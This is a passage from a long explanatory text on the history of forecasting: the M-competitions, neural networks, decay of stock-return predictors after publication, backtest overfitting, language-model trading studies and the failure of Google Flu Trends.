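M1 also included an average of six methods' forecasts, and its organisers concluded that combining a few methods improved on the individual methods combined. Averaging can help because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If the true value is 100, forecasts of 110 and 94 miss by 10 and 6, but their average, 102, misses by only 2. Forecasts of 110 and 106 miss by the same amounts in the same direction, so their average, 108, misses by 8, which is better than the first forecast but worse than the second.

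| | Forecast A | Forecast B | Average | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses on opposite sides | 110 | 94 | 102 | 2 |
| Misses on the same side | 110 | 106 | 108 | 8 |

The two errors partly cancel when they fall on opposite sides of the actual value, but when they fall on the same side, the average's error is 8, the mean of 10 and 6. Averaging can therefore never do worse than the mean of the two errors, although it can do worse than the better forecast, as in the bottom row.

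Over many forecasts, the gain from averaging two methods depends on how correlated their errors are. Suppose A and B are unbiased and their errors each have a standard deviation of 10. If the errors are independent, the average has a standard deviation of 10/√2, or about 7.1. This rises to 8.7 if their correlation is 0.5, and to 9.7 if it is 0.9. Averaging with a less accurate method can make the forecasts worse. If B's errors have a standard deviation of 20 and are independent of A's, the average has a standard deviation of 11.2, compared with 10 for A alone.

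Averaging also removes the need to pick a winner from past scores, which is where the winner's curse does its damage.

### M3 and the Theta method

A smaller second competition ran as a live test and let forecasters use outside knowledge about the series. Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020) note that simple exponential smoothing models beat ARIMA there too. Makridakis and Hibon (2000) reported the third and largest competition in *The M3-Competition* and described it as a final attempt to settle the question, but M4, M5 and M6 followed from 2018.

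M3 compared 24 methods on 3,003 series. Yearly series needed at least 14 observations, quarterly series 16 and monthly series 48, according to the University of Nicosia's *M3 competition*. The organisers kept the average rank and the percentage-better score from M1 and added the median relative absolute error, which compares a method's errors with those of a benchmark. The other two scores were the mean and median of a "symmetric" percentage error, which divides each error by the average of the forecast and the true value. This measure is not really symmetric, because when the true value is 8, a forecast of 10 gives an error of 22% and a forecast of 6 gives 29%.

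Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018) list the mean symmetric percentage errors of several entries in *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*:

| Method | One period ahead | Average of all horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Theta | 8.4 | 13.0 |
| Damped-trend smoothing | 8.8 | 13.6 |
| Box-Jenkins | 9.2 | 14.0 |
| Automated neural network | 9.0 | 14.1 |
| Single exponential smoothing | 9.5 | 14.4 |
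| Holt's smoothing with trend | 9.0 | 14.6 |
| Naive, adjusted for season | 10.5 | 15.5 |

Makridakis and Hibon concluded that M3 supported the earlier findings, but Hyndman points out that the two best methods did not look simple. One was ForecastPro, a commercial program that chose between smoothing and ARIMA models for each series. The other was the winner, Theta, which its inventors described in a highly complicated way. In 2003, Hyndman and a colleague showed that Theta amounts to averaging two simple methods, a straight-line trend and a form of exponential smoothing.

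Theta's error was 16% below the naive benchmark's and 10% below single smoothing's. Gaps of this size over 3,003 series are unlikely to be due to luck, and *The M3 Competition* (2005) reanalyzed the results and found significant differences in the methods' accuracy. Box-Jenkins also beat single smoothing this time, but it still trailed damped smoothing, which a computer could run in moments.

### What a small neural network does

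The M3 organisers had hoped to attract researchers who worked on neural networks. Forecasters had first tried networks in 1964, but interest grew only after backpropagation, an efficient way to calculate how each of a network's weights affects its error, became widespread. Networks appealed to forecasters because they can represent curved relationships, whereas an ordinary autoregression adds up past values in fixed proportions.

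Julian Faraway and Chatfield, the critic of 1979, gave a small example in *Time series forecasting with neural networks* (1998). They used monthly counts of international airline passengers from 1949 to 1960. Their network takes two past values, last month's count and the count from the same month a year earlier, and passes them to two "hidden units". Each unit computes a weighted sum and squashes it into the range from 0 to 1 with the function S(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). A last weighted sum turns the two results into a forecast. With one of the sets of weights that they found, and with passengers counted in hundreds of thousands, the network is:

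unit 1 = S(−27.61 + 4.19 × last month + 4.62 × last year)

unit 2 = S(−0.86 + 0.05 × last month + 0.23 × last year)

forecast = −4.62 − 0.14 × unit 1 + 16.10 × unit 2

If last month's count was 4.0 and last year's was 4.2, unit 1 is almost exactly 1, unit 2 is 0.576, and the forecast is 4.51, or 451,000 passengers.

The program finds the nine weights by starting from random values and adjusting them repeatedly to reduce the squared error on past data. Faraway and Chatfield restarted it many times and got seven different solutions. Another of these has quite different weights but forecasts 4.50 for the same inputs. An analyst can therefore learn little from the weights about how the series behaves, and has to run the program many times to be reasonably sure of a good solution.

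Larger networks had a worse problem. Faraway and Chatfield fitted their models to the first eleven years and forecast the twelfth. The table gives the sum of squared errors for four of the models.

| Model | Estimated numbers | Error on the first 11 years | Error on the final year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, all of the last 13 months, four hidden units | 61 | 0.26 | 4.12 |
| Network, three chosen months, one hidden unit | 6 | 1.18 | 0.33 |
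| Linear regression, same three months | 4 | 1.18 | 0.32 |
| Box-Jenkins | 2 | 1.08 | 0.39 |

The largest network fitted the past four times as closely as Box-Jenkins but forecast about ten times worse, so it had clearly overfitted. The small network forecast well only with inputs that the statisticians had chosen from their knowledge of such series, and a regression with no hidden units matched it. One year of one series is too little data to rank the bottom three models. When Faraway and Chatfield forecast the last 18 months instead, no network did as well as Box-Jenkins.

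### Breakthrough or passing fad

Promoters made much larger claims. One writer said in 1993 that the whole process could be automated, so that "people with little knowledge of either forecasting or neural nets" could produce reasonable forecasts quickly. In 1994 a reviewer compared twelve commercial packages and strongly recommended one whose publicity made claims that two other reviewers called "totally unsubstantiated". Researchers applied neural networks to exchange rates, share prices and company accounts, and usually reported that the networks beat conventional methods.

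Chatfield (1993) asked in an editorial whether neural networks were a forecasting breakthrough or a passing fad. He complained that many comparisons did not use the best statistical practice for the rival methods, which can make neural networks look better than they are. Faraway and Chatfield added that researchers are more likely to publish results that favour a new method.

In a 1998 review, Monica Adya and Fred Collopy assessed 48 studies from 1988 to 1994 that applied neural networks to business forecasting and prediction. They checked whether each study had compared its network properly with alternatives and whether it had built the network competently. Only eleven passed both checks. Adya and Collopy also counted another eleven that made a proper comparison and got positive results despite flaws in their networks. This was reasonable, since better networks would presumably have done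 even better. The results favoured networks in 18 of these 22 studies.

The networks won more often than a fad would be expected to, but the count is biased towards them because it includes eleven wins by flawed networks and leaves out studies in which a flawed network lost. In the eleven sound studies, networks won seven times. The other 26 studies could not support a conclusion either way.

Direct comparisons of neural networks with other methods also gave mixed results. In *Neural Network Models for Time Series Forecasts*, Hill, O'Connor and Remus (1996) tested networks against six methods on M1 data and reported that the networks did significantly better. Another team had used some of the same series in 1992 and reached a different conclusion. Linear methods did better in a contest on 296 accounting series, each with 89 observations. Networks generally did well in the Santa Fe competition,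 where the series were clearly non-linear and ran to several thousand observations. The exception was an exchange-rate series, on which the network forecast no better than a random walk.

M3 included one neural network, the automated entry in the table above. Its developers described it in *Automatic neural network modeling for univariate time series* (2000). It selected a network structure for each series and finished in the middle of the field, slightly behind Box-Jenkins.

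### Small data and the four steps

Defenders of networks could fairly reply that the M-competitions tested them where they were weakest. The longest M3 series had 126 observations. Hyndman considers that too few to fit a good network, and the 61-weight airline network shows why. The organisers also gave no information about how the series were related, and forecasters usually fitted a fresh model to each one, so a network could not apply what it learned from one product's sales to another's. A method with two or three numbers to estimate loses little under these conditions. The M-competitions therefore showed that networks were not better at that scale, but not that they were useless. The Santa Fe results had already suggested that the amount and type of data mattered.

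*Advances in forecasting with neural networks* (2011) reports a rerun, begun in 2006, on 111 of the monthly M3 series. Four networks beat the M3 network, but the best still had a symmetric error of 15.2%, against 14.9% for Theta.

The first two steps of the pattern fit the network wave reasonably well. Attention clearly surged, although the evidence on money is thinner. Dozens of published studies offered candidate models, but almost none of their developers entered M3. The third step is doubtful. Networks won on some long, non-linear series, but their wins on ordinary business data came largely from studies with weak comparisons, and they did not beat the best simple methods in open competition. The fourth step therefore does not apply. Makridakis and colleagues concluded in 2018 that networks had been neither the breakthrough nor the passing fad of Chatfield's question, since people kept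 using and improving them.

Box-Jenkins also fits the hype-cycle pattern poorly. Many statisticians in the 1970s considered it the best available method, but it had no measurable lead over smoothing in M1, and its position was slightly stronger in M3. Theta was the clearest winner of the period. We cannot tell from the 2006 contest whether its lead lasted, because the contest reused series on which Theta had already done well.

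## Stock-market predictors before and after publication, 1990–2026

Nobody could tell whether Theta's lead had lasted, but share-price predictors are easier to track. Academics publish them on a known date and prices are still recorded afterwards, so anyone can compare a predictor's returns before and after publication.

A return predictor is a fact about a company that is available today and is associated with higher or lower share returns later. Well-known examples are size (small companies have tended to earn more than large ones), value (shares that are cheap relative to the company's accounts have tended to do better) and momentum (recent winners have tended to keep winning). These predictors describe averages over many shares, so they are not much use for a single share.

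Researchers test a predictor with a long-short portfolio. Each month they rank, say, 1,000 shares by the predictor, buy the top 200 and "short" the bottom 200, which means borrowing those shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. The portfolio's return is the top group's average return minus the bottom group's. If the top group rises by 1.5% and the bottom group by 0.9%, the portfolio earns 0.6%. If the market drops and they fall by 4.0% and 4.6%, it still earns 0.6%. Movements of the whole market largely cancel out, so a portfolio based on a useless predictor should earn about zero.

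### Ninety-seven predictors

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, took 97 predictors from 80 peer-reviewed studies, rebuilt a long-short portfolio for each and tracked it to 2013. They split each portfolio's record into three periods.

| Period | Average length | Average return per month |
|---|---|---|
| Years covered by the original study | 323 months | 0.582% |
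| After the study's data ended, before publication | 56 months | 0.402% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.264% |

The predictors returned an average of about 7% a year during the periods originally studied and about 3% after publication, both before trading costs. When McLean and Pontiff compared each predictor with its own earlier record, returns were 26% lower between the end of the original study period and publication, and 58% lower after publication.

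The middle period lets them separate two causes. Journals prefer strong results, so the predictors that reach print have partly been lucky, which is the winner's curse again. That luck should stop as soon as the original data end. Investors, on the other hand, mostly learn of a predictor when the study appears. Each explanation therefore implies a different pair of declines:

| If the original return came from | Decline before publication | Decline after publication |
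|---|---|---|
| Luck alone | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong prices, which informed investors then correct | 0% | 100% |
| A lasting reward for taking risk | 0% | 0% |
| What McLean and Pontiff found | 26% | 58% |

"Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?" (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) reports that predictors' returns were 26% lower after the original studies' sample periods and 58% lower after publication. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as the most that luck could explain, because some traders had read working papers and started trading before publication. They treat the remaining 32 points as the least that publication could explain.

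Other evidence also suggests that investors were acting on the research. McLean and Pontiff found that after a predictor was published, trading volume rose in the shares concerned, and short sellers bet more heavily against those it ranked as poor. Returns were also lower for portfolios of shares that are cheap to trade, where investors can most easily exploit a wrong price. Markets were becoming more efficient over these decades, but McLean and Pontiff still found a 53% decline in returns when they compared published and unpublished predictors within the same month.

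It is less certain how much of the decline comes from luck in the original data and how much from investors trading on the published findings. McLean and Pontiff's 2013 draft, which covered 82 predictors, estimated that returns fell by about 10% after the original data ended and 35% after publication. Returns in the first year after the original data ended were also about as high as before, although any effect of luck should have disappeared immediately. McLean and Pontiff warn against reading much into single years.

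### Backtests and the number of variants

An academic has to persuade referees. Someone designing a trading strategy at home can try thousands of versions overnight and keep the best.

Traders usually score a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average yearly return above that of safe savings, divided by the standard deviation of its yearly returns. A strategy that earns 8% above savings with a standard deviation of 10% has a Sharpe ratio of 0.8. The estimate is noisy, with a standard error of roughly one divided by the square root of the number of years of data.

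Suppose a strategy buys a share when its average price over the past few days rises above its average over the past few weeks, and sells after a set loss. Five choices for the short average, three for the long one and three for the permitted loss give 45 variants. If every variant has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, the standard error of the measured ratio over five years of data is 0.45. Bailey and colleagues' approximation for the highest of N draws puts the best of the 45 about 2.2 standard errors above zero, which is a Sharpe ratio of 1.0. The best of 1,000 variants would show about 1.45. On new data, the expected Sharpe ratio of both winners is still zero.

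Backtest overfitting occurs when someone tests many versions of a trading rule on past data and picks one that did well by luck. Variants of one rule tend to perform alike, which weakens the effect, but a computer can easily make up for this by testing more of them. Bailey and colleagues add that analysts and academics rarely report how many versions they tried. Without that number, an investor looking at a Sharpe ratio of 1.0 can't tell whether the strategy is good or just the luckiest of 45 bad ones.

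*All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared the backtests of 888 trading algorithms with at least six months of later performance. The researchers worked for Quantopian, a company whose website let anyone write and backtest such algorithms. The backtested Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in the later one. Even a backtest free of overfitting would predict such a short record badly, since the standard error of a Sharpe ratio over six months is about 1.4. But the gap between backtest and later performance was also larger for strategies that their creators had backtested more often, which is explained by overfitting and not by short records alone. The backtests predicted risk, such as how much returns fluctuated, better than they predicted returns.

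A user of Quantopian's forum drew the same distinction in *Avoiding Overfit Bias*. The user wrote that algorithms with stellar backtests usually failed so soon that they must have been false wins, not real advantages that gradually faded.

### Why one study finds 35% and another 82%

Other economists have asked how many published predictors, which they often call factors, hold up at all. Hou, Xue and Zhang reported in 2020 that only 35% of the factors they rebuilt earned a statistically significant return. Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, put the share at 82.4%, using 153 factors, and showed how they got from 35% to 82.4%.

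| Step | Share of factors that replicate |
|---|---|
| Hou, Xue and Zhang's result | 35% |
| Longer data, 15 more factors, different portfolio construction | 55.6% |
| Leaving out factors that the original studies had not found significant | 61.3% |
| Adjusting returns for the factor's exposure to the whole market | 82.4% |
| Adding a standard correction for testing many factors | 75.6% |
| Using their own Bayesian correction instead | 82.4% |

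After the first step, the market adjustment adds the most. A portfolio that buys calm shares and shorts volatile ones loses money when the market rises, because the volatile shares rise more, and over a long boom its raw return may be close to zero. If it loses less than its exposure to the market implies, economists count the difference as a positive return, called alpha. Jensen and colleagues argue that theory is about alpha, so a test of raw returns will wrongly fail some good factors. Their case for this adjustment is strong, but the first step is harder to judge. Some 20 points can depend on the sample and on details such as whether to compare the top and bottom third of shares or the top and bottom tenth, which is a reason to be careful with either headline number.

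The two sides also disagree about how to interpret a large number of factors. The standard correction treats each additional factor as another chance of a false positive, so it requires stronger evidence for each one. Jensen and colleagues sort the factors into 13 themes of closely related ones. If several measures of value predict returns in many of the 93 countries in their data, each result makes the others more believable. Their model starts by assuming that every factor earns nothing, then updates the estimates using this shared evidence.

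However, a factor "replicates" here if its average return over the whole record is distinguishable from zero, and that record includes the years in which researchers found the factor. A factor that returned 0.6% a month for 30 years and 0.3% for the next ten averages 0.525% and may well replicate, even though its return has halved. So most factors can replicate while the typical factor's return falls by 58%.

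Jensen and colleagues also consider some shrinkage normal. A doubtful reader who sees an estimate of 0.6% should expect the true value to lie between zero and 0.6%, so a lower return later is no surprise. They concede that returns fell somewhat more than their model predicts, and that trading or data mining could explain the extra drop for the strongest factors. They cite a study by Jacobs and Müller that found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. Either explanation fits that result, since luck in American data would not have inflated returns elsewhere, and investors may mostly use American research to trade American shares. Kelly and Pedersen both work at AQR, an investment firm that may use similar techniques.

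### How crowding removes a profit

Suppose a share trades at $100 and good news makes it worth $110. One fund works this out, buys at about $100 and earns $10 as everyone else catches up. If fifty funds work it out at the same moment, their buying takes the price to $109 within minutes. A fund that buys at that price earns $1, which may not cover the cost of trading. The forecast of $110 is correct in both cases, but it earns less when many funds act on it at once.

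When investors trade on a published predictor, they reduce its return, an effect economists call crowding. This is the opposite of what Crum feared in 1929, when a gloomy forecast could have helped to fulfil itself. Crowding should shrink a return without eliminating it, because investors have no reason to continue once the remaining gain no longer covers their costs and risks. The returns on McLean and Pontiff's predictors shrank but did not disappear, and they held up better among small, volatile and thinly traded shares, which are costlier and riskier to trade.

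A falling return does not prove crowding, though. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) lists changes in risk, trading costs and the mix of shares, as well as chance, as other possible causes. *What Useful Alphas?* (2026) reports that restricting published predictors to large companies and the years after 2005 cuts their returns by about 85%, and that returns were much smaller in those years whether or not a predictor had already been published. Cheaper trading and the growth of hedge funds could have reduced returns even if no one had read the research. McLean and Pontiff's same-month comparison suggests that publication matters as well, but their data end in 2013.

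### Language models that read the news

Soon after ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, researchers asked whether it could trade. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, gave its underlying models news headlines about 4,123 American companies and asked whether each was good, bad or neutral for the company's shares. The models' training data ended in September 2021, so the study used headlines from October 2021 to May 2024 to guard against data leakage. With GPT-4 rating the headlines, a portfolio rebuilt each day to buy shares with good headlines and short those with bad ones earned an average of 0.34% a day before costs.

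GPT-4 matched the direction of the market's first reaction on about 90% of days, but nobody could trade on that, because the price had moved by the time the portfolio bought. The 0.34% daily profit came from the slower drift over the next day or so, mainly in small companies and after bad news. Replacing every holding daily takes four one-dollar trades for each dollar held long and dollar sold short. If each trade costs 0.1%, the total is 0.4% a day, more than the profit. Lopez-Lira and Tang say that only traders with very low costs, such as market makers, could exploit the pattern.

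Its Sharpe ratio fell in each period. The last column applies the same rule for the standard error as above.

| Period | Sharpe ratio, before costs | Rough standard error |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 6.54 | 2.0 |
| 2022 | 3.68 | 1.0 |
| 2023 | 2.33 | 1.0 |
| January–May 2024 | 1.22 | 1.5 |

This looks like crowding, and Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that prices became more efficient as investors adopted language models. They call the evidence suggestive, which seems right. No single decline is much larger than the noise, though the steady downward direction is more convincing. The largest decline also came between 2021 and 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT was public, so it must have another cause.

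According to *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026), Didisheim and colleagues built a strategy from language-model summaries of news articles, after removing what ordinary share characteristics already predict. Its five-year average Sharpe ratio fell from peaks near 4.5 to between 2.1 and 2.5 after 2018, when similar models became widely available. They attribute the decline to crowding. The drop is large for a five-year average, though measuring it from the peaks makes it look larger.

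*Financial Language Models as Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems for News-Based Trading* (2026) reports that a strategy based on the language model LLaMA-3 had a Sharpe ratio of 2.85 between June 2024 and January 2026, after costs of 0.05%. If that is right, the profit from this kind of trading had not disappeared by 2024. But some of the reported figures are inconsistent. A rival strategy based on counting positive and negative words reportedly gained 0.08% on an average day but lost 9% overall. Given the reported volatility, that average daily gain should have produced a profit of around 30%. *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News* (2026) used a placebo test to check how much of the price movement after news is due to the news, and found that taking this drift at face value would mislead traders who use strategies of this kind.

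### Live and masked tests of AI traders

Chatbots can now search the web and place orders themselves, which makes live tests easier. *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (Chen and Pu, 2026) reports the best result in AI's favour. Every trading day from April 2025, a language model searched the web for news on each of the roughly 1,000 largest American companies and scored its shares from −5 to 5. A portfolio of the 20 highest-scoring shares, bought at the next morning's opening and replaced a day later, gained about 50% by January 2026, against 26% for the index. The outcomes had not yet happened when the model scored the shares, and trading costs were less than a tenth of the gain. Adjusted for six standard factors, the extra return was 0.184% a day, about 2.5 standard errors from zero.

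The result is decent evidence of skill, but it covers only nine months of a rising market and one narrow group of shares. The advantage shrank quickly beyond the top 20, and the lowest-scoring shares did no worse than the market. Chen and Pu think this is because companies disguise bad news too well for the model to detect it. The choice of 20 may also have improved the result, since researchers can pick a favourable cut-off. Chen and Pu describe the draft as preliminary.

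*From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replayed the Chinese stock market from January 2024 to April 2026 with company names and dates hidden, to stop models from using remembered history. In a check on one model, it recommended a "defensive blue-chip" when shown real share codes, although its only other information was price data, which don't show what kind of company a share belongs to. It declined to trade in all 25 cases when given the same data without the codes.

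Five of the ten language models beat the index, which gained 36.9%. Zhu and colleagues then divided each model's return into the parts due to being in the market, to broad styles such as buying recent winners, and to the choice of individual shares. The table shows the results for five of the ten models, in percentage points averaged over repeated runs, with the market and style parts added together.

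| Model | Total return | From market and styles | From choice of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +70.3 | +71.0 | −0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +51.8 | +51.6 | +0.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | +36.9 | +51.8 | −14.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +23.4 | +61.9 | −38.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | −23.7 | +54.1 | −77.8 |

Nine of the ten language models lost money through their choice of shares. Zhu and colleagues also list eight conventional machine-learning models, six of which beat the index. The best of these did slightly better than the best language model, so the language models had no clear lead over cheaper methods.

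Both results may be right, because Chen and Pu's model had access to news while the masked models saw only prices. Hiding a company's name also removes knowledge that an investor could legitimately use. The masked test shows that language models are poor at picking shares from price charts, but it doesn't test how well they interpret news.

*AI-Trader* (2025) tested six models live in American shares, Chinese shares and cryptocurrencies. The models beat the market more easily where trading was heavy, and whether their results held up across markets depended on how well they controlled risk. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) and *StockBench* (2025) found that models that did well on ordinary language-model tests did not reliably trade well.

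### A different order of steps

Finance fits the four-step pattern better than barometers or early neural networks did, but the steps come in a different order. Researchers produced many candidate predictors, and a good share of them beat the benchmark of zero, at least before costs. Much of the money came after investors read about the successful ones, and it probably caused part of the decline that followed. In most waves, critics blame later disappointment on models that were never as good as they looked, but here a model could disappoint because it was right and investors acted on it.

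The average predictor kept about two-fifths of its original return after publication. The live records of AI traders are still too short to show whether any real advantage will last.

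## Google Flu Trends and the big-data years, 2008–2015

By 2008, internet companies held records of what hundreds of millions of people searched for, bought and wrote. Enthusiasts called such records "big data" and expected them to transform forecasting. In *The End of Theory*, Anderson (2008), who edited the technology magazine *Wired*, went further and argued that science no longer needed hypotheses. He pointed out that Google ranked web pages and translated languages without any theory of either, and he thought scientists with enough data could likewise let computers look for patterns.

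In March 2012 six US federal agencies committed more than $200 million to tools for storing, analysing and sharing large data sets, according to the White House's *Obama Administration Unveils "Big Data" Initiative* (2012). Most of the projects it listed were in fields such as genetics, defence and earth science and had little to do with forecasting. The best-known forecasting project of the period was Google Flu Trends.

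### Fifty million search terms

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks flu by collecting reports from nearly 3,000 health-care providers on the share of visits that involve flu-like symptoms, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. The figures lag by one to two weeks. In November 2008 Google launched Google Flu Trends, which estimated the same share with a delay of about a day by counting searches that people tend to make when ill. Forecasters call estimating the present "nowcasting".

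Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, described how they built it. They took the 50 million most common searches in the United States and calculated what fraction of all searches each one made up, week by week. The CDC data for building the model covered 128 weeks in each of nine regions, or 1,152 data points. They tried every search term on its own as a predictor of the CDC figures in every region, which meant fitting 450 million models, and ranked the terms by how well they matched weeks left out of the fitting. Then they added the top terms together one at a time. Accuracy was best with 45 terms, so they kept those. The final model had a single input, the combined share of searches that used any of the 45 terms:

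log-odds of a flu-like visit = β₀ + β₁ × log-odds of a flu-related search

(The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p).)

Ginsberg and colleagues tested the model on 42 later weeks of data that they had not used to build it. Across the regions, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures, where 1 means the two rise and fall in exact proportion. They also sent the CDC weekly estimates from early versions of the model during the 2007–08 flu season.

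This was a more careful test than many that neural-network researchers ran in the 1990s, but it had two weaknesses. First, correlation ignores constant errors. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) points out that forecasts of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with outcomes of 12, 13, 14 and 15. Second, Ginsberg and colleagues reported no comparison with a naive benchmark, such as the CDC's latest published figure.

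### Why chance matches were certain

Anyone who compares one series with 50 million others will find some that match it by luck. If two unrelated series have n independent observations each, their correlation will usually be near zero, with a standard error of roughly 1/√n. The luckiest of 50 million will be about 5.6 standard errors above zero. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so the calculation needs an adjustment for small samples, which gives

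best correlation ≈ tanh(5.6 / √(n − 3))

where tanh is a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1.

| Independent observations | Best match among 50 million unrelated series |
|---|---|
| 20 | about 0.9 |
| 50 | about 0.7 |
| 100 | about 0.5 |
| 1,152 | about 0.16 |

Google's 1,152 data points were far from independent, so they do not put it safely in the bottom row. Flu levels one week are close to those of the week before, the nine regions tend to rise and fall together, and the data covered only four winters. The effective number of observations was probably a few dozen at most, and with so few, an unrelated series can match very well.

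A stricter filter can deal with this problem. Castle (2021), in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, gives the example of 10,000 candidate variables and 100 observations. If each irrelevant variable has a one-in-10,000 chance of passing the filter, about one will be kept. With 50 million candidates, the same threshold would keep about 5,000, so the analyst would need a threshold of one in 50 million to keep only about one. Castle concludes that overfitting comes from careless selection and is not an inevitable result of starting with a lot of data.

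Google chose its search terms with some care. It favoured terms that matched flu levels in all nine regions, and the top 45 all concerned flu, related illnesses or their treatment, a list that random noise would not have produced. The larger difficulty was that many unrelated searches also rise every winter. Of the next 55 terms, 19 had nothing to do with flu, including searches about high-school basketball. Adding the 81st term, "oscar nominations", sharply reduced accuracy. Stopping at 45 terms excluded the obvious cases, but searches for a cough remedy may also follow the season as much as the virus. This problem could not show up in the 2007–08 test weeks because they covered another ordinary winter flu season.

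### Missing a pandemic, then overshooting

A new strain of flu, H1N1 or "swine flu", reached the United States in the spring of 2009. Flu-like illness peaked that spring at 2.7% of doctor visits nationally, while Google's estimate reached only 1.5%. In *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (2013), Olson, Konty and colleagues measured how far each series rose above its normal level for the time of year and found that Google had picked up about 3% of the spring wave.

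Researchers at Google and the CDC investigated the failure and found that nearly half of the search volume in the original model concerned complications of flu, such as bronchitis and pneumonia, which people searched for less than expected in 2009. People may also search differently when they fall ill in warm weather. In September 2009 Google replaced the model with one that used about 160 terms, mostly about symptoms, and kept only 11 of the original terms. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) reports that the new model's correlation with the CDC data for the first wave was 0.95, against 0.29 for the old one. But Google had used data from that wave to build the new model, so the 0.95 doesn't show how well it would predict new data.

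Olson and colleagues compared both versions with official data for the period used to build them and for the period afterwards. The table shows the share of the weekly variation in flu that each version accounted for.

| Area | Original model, building period | Original model, afterwards | Rebuilt model, building period | Rebuilt model, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
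| Mid-Atlantic | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| New York | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.77 |

The fit got worse in five of the six comparisons. A pandemic so soon after launch was bad luck for the original model, but the rebuilt one could be tested over more than three years. From August 2011 to September 2013 it overestimated flu in 100 out of 108 weeks. In the winter of 2012–13 its estimate peaked at 10.6% of doctor visits, three weeks after the CDC's figure peaked at 6.1%. In the worst weeks Google's number was more than double the CDC's. The journal *Nature* reported the error in February 2013, and Google Flu Trends, which had been the standard success story of big data, became the standard warning about it.

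### Beaten by old data

The most widely cited critique, by Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in March 2014. It compared Google's estimates with ones that anybody could make from the CDC's own figures, even though those arrive late. *Twitter* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014), a later reply to a letter about the critique, stressed that not all big-data projects shared these problems.

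Google's model had a mean absolute error (MAE) of 0.486 percentage points, against 0.311 for a simple model that used delayed CDC data and the time of year. Even three-week-old CDC figures gave a better estimate of current flu levels. When the critics combined the two sources, the MAE fell to 0.232, a quarter below the figure for CDC data alone. Google's search data therefore contained information that the official figures lacked, but its model used that information poorly. The model's errors were also predictable, since one overestimate usually followed another. The engineers could have corrected the model by feeding in each new CDC report, much as the Wharton forecasters had corrected their equations every quarter in the 1960s.

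The critics blamed "big data hubris", the often unstated assumption that big data can replace ordinary data collection and analysis instead of adding to them. The charge fits Anderson's essay better than it fits the engineers, since Ginsberg and colleagues had written that their system was not designed to replace traditional surveillance. Still, leaving the CDC's latest figure out of the model in effect treats search data as a substitute for it.

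### Google's search engine or public panic?

Google's engineers blamed the overestimates on press coverage, which led healthy people to look up flu out of curiosity. Ginsberg and colleagues had warned in 2009 that panic could have this effect.

The critics thought changes to Google's search engine were the more likely cause. Google reported 86 changes in June and July 2012 alone. In June 2011 it had announced that it was suggesting additional searches, so a person who looked up flu might see a suggestion to search for flu treatments, and clicking it could count as another sign of illness. In February 2012 it reported that people who searched for a symptom such as a fever would also see possible diagnoses. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell a cold from flu, closely tracked the errors in Google's flu estimates. If this explanation is right, Google caused its own distribution shift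 by changing the search habits that Flu Trends relied on.

The timing supports the search-engine explanation. The overestimates began in August 2011, well before the alarming winter of 2012–13, and continued through the 2011–12 season, when people had little reason to panic. Flu was so mild that season that the Mid-Atlantic states never had consecutive weeks above the epidemic threshold.

The critics also pointed out that the 2009 model had coped with earlier scares, over bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009, but this argument is weaker because Google had used data from both periods to build the model. Cook and colleagues also left two weeks in the spring of 2009 out of their accuracy figures because of the enormous media attention, which suggests that news could distort the searches badly. Changes to the search engine probably explain the persistent error, and panic may well have enlarged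 the 2012–13 peak. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Google never published its full list of search terms.

### What search data were worth

Google revised the model again in 2013 and 2014, and closed the service in August 2015. Researchers kept working with the data.

*Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (Yang, Santillana and Kou, 2015) presented a model, ARGO, that adds individual search terms to the CDC's past figures. ARGO re-estimates its weights every week from the previous two years of data, so a term that stops tracking flu loses its influence. It also penalises complexity, and on average it kept only 14 of 100 available terms. The table shows each method's MAE divided by that of a naive benchmark that repeats the CDC's figure for the previous week, so anything above 1 is worse than the benchmark.

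| Method | 2009–2015 | 2011–12 | 2012–13 | 2013–14 | 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 1.83 | 3.28 | 5.03 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Autoregression on the last three CDC figures | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Autoregression plus Google Flu Trends | 0.89 | 1.31 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| ARGO | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.53 |

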